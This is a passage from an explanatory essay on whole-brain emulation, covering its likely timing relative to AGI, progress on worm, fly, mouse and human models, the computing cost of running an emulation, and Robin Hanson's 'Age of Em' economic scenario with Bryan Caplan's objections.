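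Each batch of neurons needs one to three months to mature. Accurate simulations of molecules might replace most of these experiments, though according to the memo, researchers would still need at least one batch to check the results. The mouse test has to wait until the update rules are good enough to try. The human scan has to wait for the mouse test, because scanning destroys the brain and the team could not go back to record an important protein it had missed.

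These ranges add up to 7 to 20 months. The memo gives six months as a very optimistic total, which assumes that simulations largely work, every step succeeds the first time and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment. More than a year is more realistic, and a careful team might add monkeys as a step between the mouse and the person. The memo's summary says emulation could come "several years" after AGI, but its main text says at least about a year.

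A much faster scanning method would shorten the last two steps. The researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, proposed a plan that he thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue that included Anders Sandberg, discusses whether molecular barcoding would delay the plan. Barcoding means infecting neurons with viruses that give each one a unique genetic label, so that sequencing can show which neurons connect. The memo objects that barcoding would require infecting all 86 billion neurons in a living brain and doesn't record all the spatial and molecular detail that imaging does. Its author doubts that even a superintelligent AI would find a fundamentally better way to scan, but admits he hasn't tried very hard to think of one.

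The physical steps are good evidence that emulation would not follow human-level AI within weeks, but much weaker evidence that it would follow within a year or two, since someone would also have to want an emulation enough to fund it. In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, 49 forecasters gave a median probability of 1.5% in December 2024, with a range from 0.1% to 30%. They may have had a weaker kind of AI in mind than the memo does. In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the U.S.'s employment to population* (2024), the median forecast was that 37.5% of Americans would still have jobs five years after AGI, which seems inconsistent with AI that can do everything.

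### Emulation as a safer route to advanced AI

Some people want emulation to come first because they think it would be safer. An accurate emulation of a decent person would start with that person's values, whereas developers of designed AI have to instil values by training and may fail. Trusted people could then copy themselves to supervise other AI, or improve their own abilities until they could protect everyone else. Even the net-harm post says a finished human emulation would probably be worth its risks. It objects to what the research would produce before then.

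He also thinks shortcuts could ruin the safety advantage. If a team doesn't know how some part of the brain works, it may train an artificial network to fill the gap. Performance is the easiest thing to train for, so the patched emulation might be capable but only partly human. It might seem like the original person for thirty seconds, then become less like them as its artificial learning rules took over.

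The memo gives reasons to doubt even careful emulations. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and small genetic differences all change how people learn and feel, so slightly wrong update rules could produce someone who is in effect drunk or insane. Developers can also inspect and test a language model far more thoroughly than a person, and a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy after waking up as software. By the memo's estimates, emulations would cost far more to run than either AI or human employees, so it would be hard to use large numbers of them to supervise AI.

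On copying human values, the memo's author argues that language models already contain a detailed picture of them, and that researchers can interview living people without destroying their brains. That is a fair answer if the goal is information about human values, but it is less convincing if the goal is a powerful system that cares about people, because a system can predict what people value without valuing it itself.

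Emulations would have more time to matter if AI development paused or stalled. The memo's author thinks a stall is unlikely to happen at just the level where AI can help build emulations but can't outperform them. He takes a pause more seriously and calculates what another $100 million of emulation research before AGI would achieve. Suppose governments agree on a pause after AGI arrives, and the agreement has the same chance *h* of collapsing each month. If emulations take *T* months to build, finishing Δ months sooner raises the chance that they arrive before the collapse by about

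*h*Δ*e*<sup>−*hT*</sup>

This probability is small if the pause is very stable, because emulations will arrive in time even without the money, or very unstable, because they will be too late even with it. It is largest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it equals Δ/(*eT*). The memo puts *T* at 12 months and guesses that the money would save 0.3 months, so the probability is at most 0.9%. Its author considers 0.3% more realistic. He multiplies this by a 1% chance that the world agrees on a pause and emulations turn out to be useful, and by an assumed 10-percentage-point cut in the risk of an existential catastrophe if they arrive in time. On these figures, $100 million would lower the risk by 0.0003 percentage points.

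The 1% is a guess, and the result is proportional to it. The calculation is also for donors deciding whether to fund more research now, not for governments judging whether emulations would be useful during a pause. Even on the memo's account, emulations would eventually arrive if the pause held.

Even if emulations came first, they might not stay ahead for long. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that designed AI would still arrive later, so the world would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a discussion on LessWrong, raises the hypothesis that something more effective would become available almost as soon as emulations existed. In that case, an early emulation might help with safety only if it worked quickly or persuaded others to wait.

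### What would put emulation first

The most informative result from neuroscience would be an emulated mouse that remembered its training, as in the test the 2008 roadmap proposed for snails, and kept learning normally for weeks. If it used update rules measured in other mice, that would suggest researchers can get those rules right without recording every brain for years. It would also help if the rules were simple. The memo's estimate of the number of measurements needed to find them ranges from one million to a hundred million or more, and the lower end would make a fast programme much more plausible.

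More money could also change the order. The memo concedes that funding on the scale of AI research, hundreds of billions of dollars, would bring emulation closer, but says anyone is unlikely to spend that much before AGI. Such a programme would still have to avoid giving AI companies what they need to build AGI first. If researchers ran realistic emulations of mice for several years and no AI company found anything useful in them, the spillover argument would look much weaker.

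Even if neuroscience succeeded, emulation would probably not come first unless designed AI also slowed down. Signs of a lasting slowdown would include years without improvement on long tasks, despite continued investment, and robots that still couldn't manage ordinary housework. Traders in a small prediction market, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, put the chance at 38% if nobody has built human-level AI by other means before then. A pause in AI development could put emulation first only if it began before AI reached human level, didn't restrict brain research, and lasted, on Schons's optimistic estimate, until at least the late 2040s.

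## How far brain emulation has got and what a human emulation would require

Nobody has yet emulated the nervous system of any animal, not even the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. Researchers have made the most progress on mapping wiring. They know which neurons connect to which in several small animals, but they know much less about what those neurons do. The table shows where work stands on the five species in the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues.

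| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | Furthest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About ten individuals | About half | 136 neurons steering a virtual body |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | 70–80% | Separate circuits, such as one that controls the eyes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | One female brain, one male brain with nerve cord | Tens of thousands | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
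| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | 1 million | Patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under 0.0001% of the brain | Hundreds | 86 billion neurons with guessed wiring |

### The worm

Researchers published the connectome of the worm C. elegans in 1986, but there is still no working digital worm, partly because researchers also need recordings from living neurons, which are hard to get. They usually give the worm a gene for a protein that glows when a neuron is active, then film the glow through a microscope. The best recordings cover about half of the neurons for a few minutes. Max Schons writes in Asimov Press that a crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second, and that no current algorithm can follow all the shapes its body makes.

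The worm's wiring also predicts its neural activity less well than one might expect. In an experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't travel as the connectome predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that often act this way, and no worm model includes them.

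The most advanced worm model is probably BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. They divided each of 136 neurons into compartments less than 2 micrometres long and modelled 14 types of ion channel, the pores that let charge through a cell's membrane. They checked five representative neurons against electrical recordings and based the settings of the rest on neurons with similar functions. Then they adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, and connected the network to a virtual body with 96 muscles. The body's movements change what the neurons sense, and the virtual worm zigzags along a chemical gradient as real worms do.

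When the team removed the synapses from BAAIWorm, the model worm could no longer move forward properly, so the wiring evidently contributes to the behaviour. But many different sets of synaptic strengths can produce similar activity, so a good match with recordings doesn't show that the team found the real worm's values. BAAIWorm may therefore be closer to a simulation than an emulation. It also leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces only one behaviour.

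Researchers can also ignore the biology and train an artificial network to predict a worm's neural activity from past recordings. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained networks on data from 284 worms that could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. If the trend they found continues, predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. A connectome is useful partly because it rules out most of the possibilities that such a network would otherwise have to eliminate using data.

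### The fly

The best evidence that a connectome can predict what a brain does comes from the fruit fly. Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the wiring of a female fly's brain into a working model with very few additions. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how they did it:

1. They took about 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses from the connectome.
2. They used existing predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits its targets. Acetylcholine counted as excitatory, and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. Neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine also counted as excitatory.
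3. They set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses in it. If neuron *j* makes *n* synapses onto neuron *i*, the strength is *w* = *W* × *s* × *n*, where *s* is +1 for an excitatory neuron and −1 for an inhibitory one. *W* is the same for every synapse in the brain.
4. They gave every neuron the same simple rule. Its voltage rises or falls with each incoming signal and otherwise drifts back to its resting level. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets.
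5. They chose *W* so that making the sugar-tasting neurons fire 100 times a second drove a particular motor neuron to about 80% of its maximum rate. This motor neuron helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

The rule in step 4 can be written as

*τ* d*u*/d*t* = −(*u* − *u*<sub>rest</sub>) + input

where *u* is the neuron's voltage and *τ* determines how quickly it returns to rest. Modellers call this a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It is among the cheapest models that fire at all, and it ignores the neuron's shape and most of its chemistry.

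The team then activated different sensory neurons in the model and watched which others fired. They also silenced neurons one group at a time to see which ones a behaviour needed. They checked the results in real flies by comparing them with recordings, silencing the same neurons genetically, and switching neurons on with light. The model was right in 91% of 164 experimental predictions about feeding and grooming. It also led the team to discover that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

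The team fitted only one number, *W*, so they can't have got these results by adjusting thousands of settings until the answers came out right. The wiring must therefore contain a lot of information about how signals travel through these circuits. But both circuits were already well understood, and behaviour that depends more on memory or mood may be harder to predict. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report that praises the model, so the report's assessment isn't independent.

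The model is also much less active than a real brain. Its neurons fire only when stimulated, whereas many real neurons fire spontaneously. Schons's Asimov Press article points out that most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test and that the model does not fly, socialise, sing or learn. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody had yet run a model of the whole fly brain with all its neurons at their natural resting activity. The model also leaves out most of what dopamine does, because its dopamine neurons only excite their targets.

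### What a walking virtual fly shows

Shiu's model has no body, but other groups have built detailed virtual flies. NeuroMechFly has 65 body segments and 122 ways for its joints to move. A second virtual fly, by Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025), can walk, fly and make rapid turns. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, an artificial neural network trained to imitate the paths of real flies controls this second fly. A designed AI can therefore make a virtual fly move convincingly without a connectome.

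This makes videos of virtual flies hard to interpret. If someone connects a brain model to such a body, the model might control every leg, or it might only choose when to turn while a trained controller moves the legs. The same distinction matters for the embodied fly that Eon Systems, a company in which Shiu holds equity, presented in March 2026. A good test would be to scramble the connectome. If the fly still walks, something other than the connectome is producing the walking. Silencing a neuron in the model should also change the virtual fly's behaviour in the way it changes a real fly's.

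A new connectome should make it easier to connect brain and body. The neurons that move a fly's legs and wings are in its nerve cord, roughly the equivalent of a spinal cord, but Shiu's model covers only the brain. Researchers had already mapped nerve cords, but from other flies. Berg and colleagues (2025) mapped the brain and nerve cord of a single male, about 166,000 neurons. Modellers can now follow a path within one animal from the eyes to the neurons that drive the legs. They still have to estimate how strongly each synapse acts.

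Researchers working on zebrafish larvae may be the first to combine a nearly complete recording of brain activity with a connectome from the same animal. They filmed about 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours, at one image a second, and then sliced and scanned its brain. According to Asimov Press, the project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and its team expected to finish the connectome in 2026. Researchers could then test how well a vertebrate's wiring predicts its neurons' activity.

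### Mapping a mouse brain and a human brain

A mouse emulation would depend heavily on predicting each neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. Microscopes can record about a million mouse neurons at once, roughly twice a second, but that is little more than 1% of the brain. Because tissue scatters light, microscopes can resolve individual cells only within about 1.5 millimetres of the surface. Zanichelli and colleagues see no way around this limit in the foreseeable future, and expect modellers to rely on prediction instead. There is some evidence that this can work. Holler and colleagues (2021) measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged them, and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger.

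Dead tissue is easier to study because researchers can scan it for as long as they like. The main obstacle is money. Schons's Asimov Press article reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, for mapping a whole mouse brain. Running twenty electron microscopes for about five years would cost $200–300 million. Having people then correct the software's mistakes in tracing neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. The whole project could take up to 17 years.

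Schons thinks researchers can now do it in about five years for $100 million. His estimate relies on three advances:

- Expansion microscopy swells the tissue with a gel, so that cheaper light microscopes can see its synapses.
- Protein barcodes give each neuron its own combination of colours, which makes it easier to follow.
- PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, cuts human correction by a factor of about 80.

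Elsewhere in the same article, Schons puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions", which seems more realistic. Dividing Wellcome's correction costs by 80 leaves about $88–260 million, and adding imaging at Wellcome's price brings the total to roughly $290–560 million. Unless barcodes reduce correction costs further, a budget of $100 million would leave at most about $12 million for imaging, roughly a sixteenth of Wellcome's lowest price. Expansion microscopy might make imaging that cheap, but nobody has used it to map a whole mouse brain at the resolution needed to trace every neuron.

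A human brain is more than a thousand times larger. The largest human sample mapped so far is a cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons removed from an epilepsy patient. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it, but experts had fully checked only 104 of the neurons when the team released the data. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning a whole human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. The images would fill at least 2 zettabytes (2 × 10<sup>21</sup> bytes).

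Schons extrapolates that, at current prices, the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. The LessWrong memo on emulation and AI gives a much lower figure of about $4 billion, based on running around 16,000 light microscopes for a year. This figure assumes that engineers can build a microscope with the speed of one system and the resolution of another. The faster system reads 946 million points a second, but its resolution is too coarse to trace every neuron. The system with fine enough resolution reads only 17 million points a second.

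### The Fudan simulation

Lu and colleagues, who built the Fudan University model of 86 billion neurons, had no human connectome to work from, so they estimated the wiring from three kinds of scan. MRI gave the density of neurons in each cube of brain tissue 3 millimetres wide. A scan that follows the movement of water along nerve fibres gave the probability of connections between cubes, and a third scan helped set how many connections stayed local. A cube contains about two million neurons on average, and the scans don't show which of them connect, so the model's connections between individual neurons are guesses.

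According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model ran on 14,012 GPUs, the chips that also run most AI. It had 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron, which Schons says is five to ten times too few. It ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a brain, depending on how often the neurons fired. Schons says it simulated about five minutes of brain time in total, which would take about ten hours at the slowest speed. He says it was slow mainly because the chips spent much of their time waiting for signals from one another.

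The team tuned the model to brain scans from a person looking at pictures, and its activity then matched the scans fairly well, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. After further training, the model could also partly predict how people rated the emotional content of the pictures. These results concern averages over millions of neurons, and many different wirings could produce the same averages. They don't show that the model had anyone's memories or felt anything about the pictures. The project does show that existing hardware can run 86 billion simple neurons together, though slowly.

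Guessing connections is also a problem in smaller models. The Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex in detail and connected those whose branches came close together, then removed connections until the density looked right. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the resulting brain is realistic only in its statistics. An individual's memories probably depend on the particular connections that such a method leaves to chance.

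### Why most models cannot learn

A connectome shows a brain at only one moment, so an emulation also needs update rules to keep behaving like the original.

Researchers understand fairly well how synapses change over a few seconds. A synapse that fires repeatedly uses up its supply of neurotransmitter and weakens until the supply recovers, and simple equations describe this accurately. Long-term learning is harder to describe. Under a popular rule, when two connected neurons fire within tens of milliseconds of each other, the synapse between them strengthens if the sending neuron fires first and weakens if the receiving neuron does. But Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the basic rule fails to predict what happens when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates, so researchers have developed more complicated versions.

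Finding out which version a living brain uses is difficult. The changes unfold over hours or days and involve long chains of chemical reactions, which researchers can't easily follow at individual synapses in a living animal. Electron microscopes show synapses clearly, but only after the animal is dead, so researchers can't use them to track how a synapse changes from one day to the next.

Measuring the rules in neurons grown in dishes, as proposed in the LessWrong memo, would cost about $100 million for a million measurements and $5–10 billion for a hundred million. The neurons might behave differently in a dish, where they lack their usual neighbours and hormones. However, most of this money might have to be spent only once, because the rules probably vary much less between people than the wiring does.

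Neuromodulators are missing from most models for similar reasons. Researchers have used mass spectrometry to identify 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides. They have sensors for dopamine, serotonin and several other common neuromodulators, but for only a few of these peptides. Without a sensor for a chemical, they can't easily see when a living brain releases it or how far it spreads. A scan could reveal which receptors each neuron has, but electron microscopes can't distinguish the receptors, and expansion microscopy can currently label only about 20 proteins in the same tissue.

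These gaps prevent an emulation from learning and could also change what it feels. Lasting moods depend on neuromodulators and slow changes in the brain, so a model without them might reproduce brief fear but not depression that lasts for a month.

### When emulations might arrive

Schons's Asimov Press article sets out three stages, each conditional on the one before:

| Stage | Likely cost | Date | How far off he could be |
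|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a fish larva's | About $100 million | In 3–8 years, so about 2029–2034 | Not given |
| First convincing mouse emulation | About $1 billion | 2030s | Ten times the cost, ten more years |
| First human emulation | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | Ten times the cost, 20–50 more years |

He calls these dates optimistic. The range for a human emulation extends almost to 2100, which is still earlier than neuroscientists' median estimate of about 2125. The budget for a human emulation is also optimistic. Schons expects the first human connectome alone to cost about $100 billion at current prices, so emulating a human for tens of billions would require scanning to become several times cheaper.

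Schons doesn't expect AI to shorten these timelines dramatically. He thinks it will greatly speed up some steps, but the work involves dozens of steps that depend on one another, and many require people to handle tissue or wait for chemical reactions. He also warns that researchers might find they need hundreds of molecular labels, rather than a few, to model a neuron accurately, which would delay emulation and make it more expensive.

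As the LessWrong memo points out, Schons's dates are for a generic human brain, because researchers will probably have to combine data from many individuals. This would not be a whole-brain emulation by the usual definition, and copying a particular person would take even longer. The memo is probably wrong that Schons has in mind a brain that can't learn, since he lists changes in wiring due to activity as one of the components any viable emulation must have.

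### What a human emulation would cost to run

Running an emulation would require a large computer. The LessWrong memo starts from a requirement of 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, which it attributes to the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues. The memo took this number from the accompanying data files; the report presents its estimates in charts and doesn't print the number in its text. Schons gives a consistent figure of about 10<sup>19</sup> in a footnote to his Asimov Press article.

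The number assumes a moderately detailed model, in which each neuron has five compartments and synapses weaken and recover with use. The computer updates everything every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second. A human brain has about 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, and each update takes about 8 operations, so the synapses need

1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second.

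The neurons add only about 2%. The memo expresses the required computing power in H100s, a type of Nvidia GPU that can do 67 × 10<sup>12</sup> suitable operations a second. Dividing the operations needed per second by that rate gives about 209,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the emulation would cost about $418,000 an hour.

That figure would be too low if the computer actually updated every synapse 10,000 times a second, because the chips would also have to fetch each synapse's data from memory for each update. By the memo's calculation, moving the data fast enough would take about 9 million chips.

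Most of these updates are unnecessary, since a typical synapse receives a signal only about once a second. Between signals its state fades predictably, so the computer can wait for the next signal and calculate the whole change at once. This takes about 100 operations instead of 80,000. But the neurons still need constant updates, and the chips lose time sending signals to one another, so the memo assumes that the total work falls by a factor of only about 25. It then doubles the work to allow for learning, and doubles the speed of each chip by using less precise arithmetic. On these assumptions the emulation would need roughly 9,000 chips for processing. The memo's appendix gives 5,000, apparently because it counts the benefit of less precise arithmetic twice.

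The error doesn't change the final cost, because memory now determines the number of chips. The computer has to store the state of every synapse, even when it is inactive. According to the memo's main text, this takes 3–5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storage alone would require 37,500 to 62,500 chips, which is more than the memo's central estimate of 20,000.

The memo's appendix explains most of the difference. The central estimate assumes that engineers can delete enough of the weakest synapses to reduce the memory required to about 2 petabytes. That would still take 25,000 chips, a figure the memo appears to round down.

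| Assumption | Memory | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All synapses kept, high estimate | 5 petabytes | 62,500 | $125,000 |
| All synapses kept, appendix estimate | 3.5 petabytes | 43,750 | $87,500 |
| Weak synapses deleted | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | $50,000 |
| Memo's rounded central estimate | About 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |

According to the appendix, nobody has tested such deletions in a biologically detailed brain model. Many weak synapses may do very little, but some could hold memories or become important later. Until someone shows that an emulated animal behaves normally without these synapses, about $90,000 an hour is a better estimate than $40,000 for this type of model on these chips.

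Newer chips would reduce the number needed. Zanichelli and colleagues mention Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, which has 288 gigabytes of memory. About 12,000 of them could hold 3.5 petabytes, though each would presumably cost more than $2 an hour. The supercomputer El Capitan already has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough for one human emulation even on the high estimate.

A more detailed model would need still more hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues say neurons might need hundreds of compartments, and their estimates leave out neuromodulators and glial cells. By the memo's figures, updating neurons with five compartments each takes about 2,200 H100s. With 500 compartments, it would take about 220,000, and processing would become the limit instead of memory.

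At $87,500 an hour, a subjective year at normal human speed would cost about $770 million. At the memo's figure of $40,000 an hour, it would cost $350 million. The memo puts the cost of a senior office worker at $200 an hour. The price of computing would have to halve about nine times to bring an emulation from $87,500 an hour down to that level.

Running an emulation faster than a brain is also difficult. The chips have 100 microseconds to complete each update and exchange signals at normal speed, but only 10 at ten times that speed. By the memo's estimate, its 20,000 chips would need about 11 microseconds just to update the neurons. More chips would help up to a point, but at a hundred times normal speed they would have only one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to travel between chips and back. Early emulations would therefore probably run at up to about five times human speed,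 according to the memo.

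## Robin Hanson's scenario of an economy run by emulations

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* is about what happens once emulations, or ems, cost less to run than people cost to employ. An emulation that costs tens of thousands of dollars an hour would not replace any workers.

### Assumptions and method

Hanson assumes in the book's *Introduction* that human brains can be emulated cheaply. He then works out the consequences using results that economists, engineers and psychologists already accept, and tries to limit his creativity to the question itself.

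He lists some simplifying assumptions in an interview with Andy Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*:

- Nobody understands ems well enough to redesign them. An operator can start, stop, copy or erase an em and change its speed, but can make only small adjustments to its mind.
- Markets are competitive and governments regulate them lightly, because economists find such markets easiest to analyse.
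- The em economy has settled down. Hanson says much less about the transition to it.
- Habits that nobody can fully explain will continue. People swear today, so ems will swear.

On the book's website, Hanson adds that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive.

Hanson's method depends most on the first assumption. If nobody can redesign ems, they keep human psychology, and he can apply what is known about human workers to them. Fitch notes that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand.

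### Why wages fall to the cost of running an em

When demand for lawyers rises today, their pay rises too, because producing another lawyer takes decades. Copying an em lawyer takes only a spare computer. As long as ems earn more than they cost to run, someone can profit by making more copies, which pushes wages down until they are close to that cost.

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson describes the wage for a job as the sum of three parts, which can be written as

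*w* = *h* + *T*/*N* + *p*

Here *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em. *T* is the cost of training an em for the job, and *N* is the number of copies made after training. *p* is the extra pay needed to get at least two productive ems to compete for the work.

Training costs almost disappear. If training one em costs $25,000 and the owner makes a million copies, each copy has to earn back two and a half cents. The last part, *p*, is included because a single em with no rivals, or all its copies acting together, could refuse to work cheaply. Hanson thinks competition will be strong enough once about 1,000 people have been scanned and about 1,000 useful adjustments to em minds are available. He expects almost all wages to then be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

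By the LessWrong memo's figures, an early emulation costs $40,000 an hour and a senior office worker costs $200. The emulation's cost must fall 200-fold to match the worker's, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(200) ≈ 7.6 halvings. This would take about 19 years if the cost halves every 2.5 years, or about 31 years if it halves every four. Starting from the higher estimate of $87,500 an hour, it would take about 22 years at the faster rate.

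At that point the employer pays $200 either way, so nothing dramatic has to happen. The table shows what follows if costs keep halving every 2.5 years. The last column applies Hanson's factor of four.

| Years after ems match the human's cost | Cost of running an em for an hour | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 | $200 |
| 5 | $50 | $50–200 |
| 10 | $12.50 | $12.50–50 |
| 20 | $0.78 | $0.78–3.13 |

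A human who does the same work as an em has to accept the same wage, since no employer will pay $200 for work available at $50. A wage of seventy-eight cents an hour would cover the cost of an em's computer but not a person's food.

In practice, wages would probably fall less smoothly. Once ems became profitable, demand for the hardware to run them would push up the price of chips until factories caught up. Governments could also intervene. Hanson told io9 that minimum wage laws could keep wages higher, but places that passed them would lose business to places that didn't. He thinks strong global coordination could limit copying, though enforcing the limits would require a lot of surveillance.

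A reader of a review of the book asked what the ems would produce. Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to exist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication.

### Clans and spurs

Because ems are cheap to copy, an employer can hire a copy of the best worker for a job and has little reason to hire the second best. In the book, Hanson therefore expects most ems to be copies of the thousand humans best suited to em jobs. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he says "the best few hundred". He describes many of the book's conclusions as weak guesses, and these numbers are best read that way.

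The first people scanned would be highly productive workers in occupations with many customers, such as software engineers and lawyers. Hanson told Fitch that companies would soon prefer younger people, who could adapt better to the new world. Em companies would then ask parents to let them scan promising children, even though the first scans would probably destroy the brain.

Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. Its members share every memory up to the moment they were copied, so he expects them to trust one another more than relatives do today. A clan could negotiate wages, invest money for its members and advise them based on the experience of millions of similar copies. It would also be legally liable for what they did, which would give it a reason to keep them honest. Firms might copy whole teams, so that colleagues who worked well together could keep doing so.

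Most ems at any one time would be "spurs", copies made to do a task lasting a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. Spurs save money because an em uses as much computing when it rests as when it works. An em that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen uses three hours of computing for each hour of work, while a copy that ends after eight hours of work uses one. In the wage example above, the cost of computing would have to halve another 1.6 times, taking about four more years, before an em that rested this much became as cheap as the office worker.

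The disadvantage of spurs is that whatever they learn is lost when they end. In many jobs workers gradually learn useful things about customers, tools and suppliers, so some ems would have to continue. Hanson estimates the overall saving from spurs at a factor of two or three. He expects ems to accept the arrangement because they will think of ending a spur as choosing not to remember an afternoon.

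Spurs could also do confidential work. A spur could inspect a company's private records, report only whether it had found a crime, and then end, which would erase its memory of everything else it had seen.

### A thousand times human speed

Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, for speeds from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. An hour of an em's experience therefore costs about the same at any speed. Slow ems are cheap only because they experience less in each calendar hour, which is why Hanson thinks retirement at a very slow speed would be affordable.

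Hanson estimates that the typical emulation runs at about a thousand times human speed. He reasons that workers want their training to stay useful throughout their careers, so a career should fit into the time the economy takes to double. If the economy doubles in a month, an emulation running at that speed experiences about 83 years in that time.

This speed also determines where ems live. Light takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 15 kilometres and back, which feels like a tenth of a second to such an em. At greater distances, conversation lags. Hanson therefore expects ems to crowd into a few very dense cities, where cooling pipes take up about half the space. Most would work in virtual offices. Those that needed a robot body would find it natural to control one about two millimetres tall.

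The LessWrong memo estimates that early emulations would run at only about five times human speed, so Hanson's typical em, which runs much faster, would need much better hardware, probably designed specially for emulation. At the memo's speed, the year or two that Hanson expects the em era to last would feel like five or ten years to ems, instead of millennia.

### How fast output grows

The em economy grows quickly because factories can make workers as well as machines. In a common textbook model, output is

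*Y* = *A* *K*<sup>*α*</sup> *L*<sup>1−*α*</sup>

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *A* is the level of technology, and *α* is about one third. If factories double the number of machines but the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 26%, because there aren't enough people to use the new machines. If they can double both, output doubles. The speed of growth then depends mostly on how long factories take to build copies of everything, including the computers that ems run on.

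Hanson estimates this in two ways. The first starts from 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took as long to make, a printer could copy itself in about a week. If the other half took ten times longer, it would need five weeks.

Hanson bases his other estimate on past growth rates. By his figures, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged and every 1,000 years when they farmed, and it has doubled about every 15 years since industry began. Growth became about 250 times faster at the first transition and 67 times faster at the second. If a third transition sped up growth by similar factors, output would double every three to twelve weeks. In the book, Hanson gives a range of one week to one month for this method, which is faster than his rounded figures imply, and elsewhere he says "every few weeks or months".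 He uses one month as his working figure.

Hanson expects the em era to be short because each past era lasted for seven to ten doublings of the economy. At one doubling a month, ten doublings would take ten months. By then the economy would be about a thousand times larger, and he thinks something else would be ready to replace the em era.

### What humans live on

Ems outcompete biological humans at nearly every job, so humans have to retire. Hanson expects humans to be rich as a group, because they own the land, shares and patents from which the em economy grows. Their wealth would grow quickly, though their share of total income would slowly fall.

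The wealth of humans as a group doesn't help people who own nothing, and Hanson told io9 that they "may or may not get charity from other humans". He recommends ensuring in advance that everyone has assets or insurance that would pay out if ems arrived, since the change might take only about five years.

### Caplan's review

Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, raised ten objections in a review of the book. Hanson answered them one by one in *Caplan on Age of Em*. The table covers the six that affect the economics least.

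| Caplan's objection | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| Hanson claims to avoid the philosophy of mind but treats ems as fully human, and hardly discusses biological humans. | Constantly avoiding words like "people" would make the book unreadable, and little happens to humans during the em era. |
| He exaggerates how much people have changed. Shakespeare's characters still seem familiar. | This is a tiny point in the introduction, and little depends on it. |
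| Humans who own most of the wealth are not "marginalised". | Audiences at his talks complained that humans were no longer at the centre, so he used their kind of language. |
| Rich people are not generally less conservative than poor people. | He had explained which meaning of "conservative" he intended, and cited studies comparing nations. |
| The book's conclusions sound shocking only because it describes robots as "dominating" prosperous humans. | The same reply as for "marginalised". |
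| Telling people that most animals have lived at subsistence level won't comfort them. | It is his job to describe the scenario, not to make readers like it. |

Caplan makes the stronger case in the first exchange. In a later reply, he points out that becoming fabulously wealthy and idle almost overnight would be a very big change for humanity. Readers would want to know, for example, how many children people would have and how politics would change. The book leaves this gap, but filling it wouldn't change the argument about wages.

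The other four objections are about which people employers would copy, how they would treat the copies, how fast the economy could grow, and whether humans would keep their property.

### Would employers copy only docile people?

Caplan asks why employers wouldn't mainly copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble, uncomplaining workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson predicts what ems will do from what ordinary humans do, so if ems are very unusual humans, many of his predictions fail. Caplan concludes that most of the book's details are wrong.

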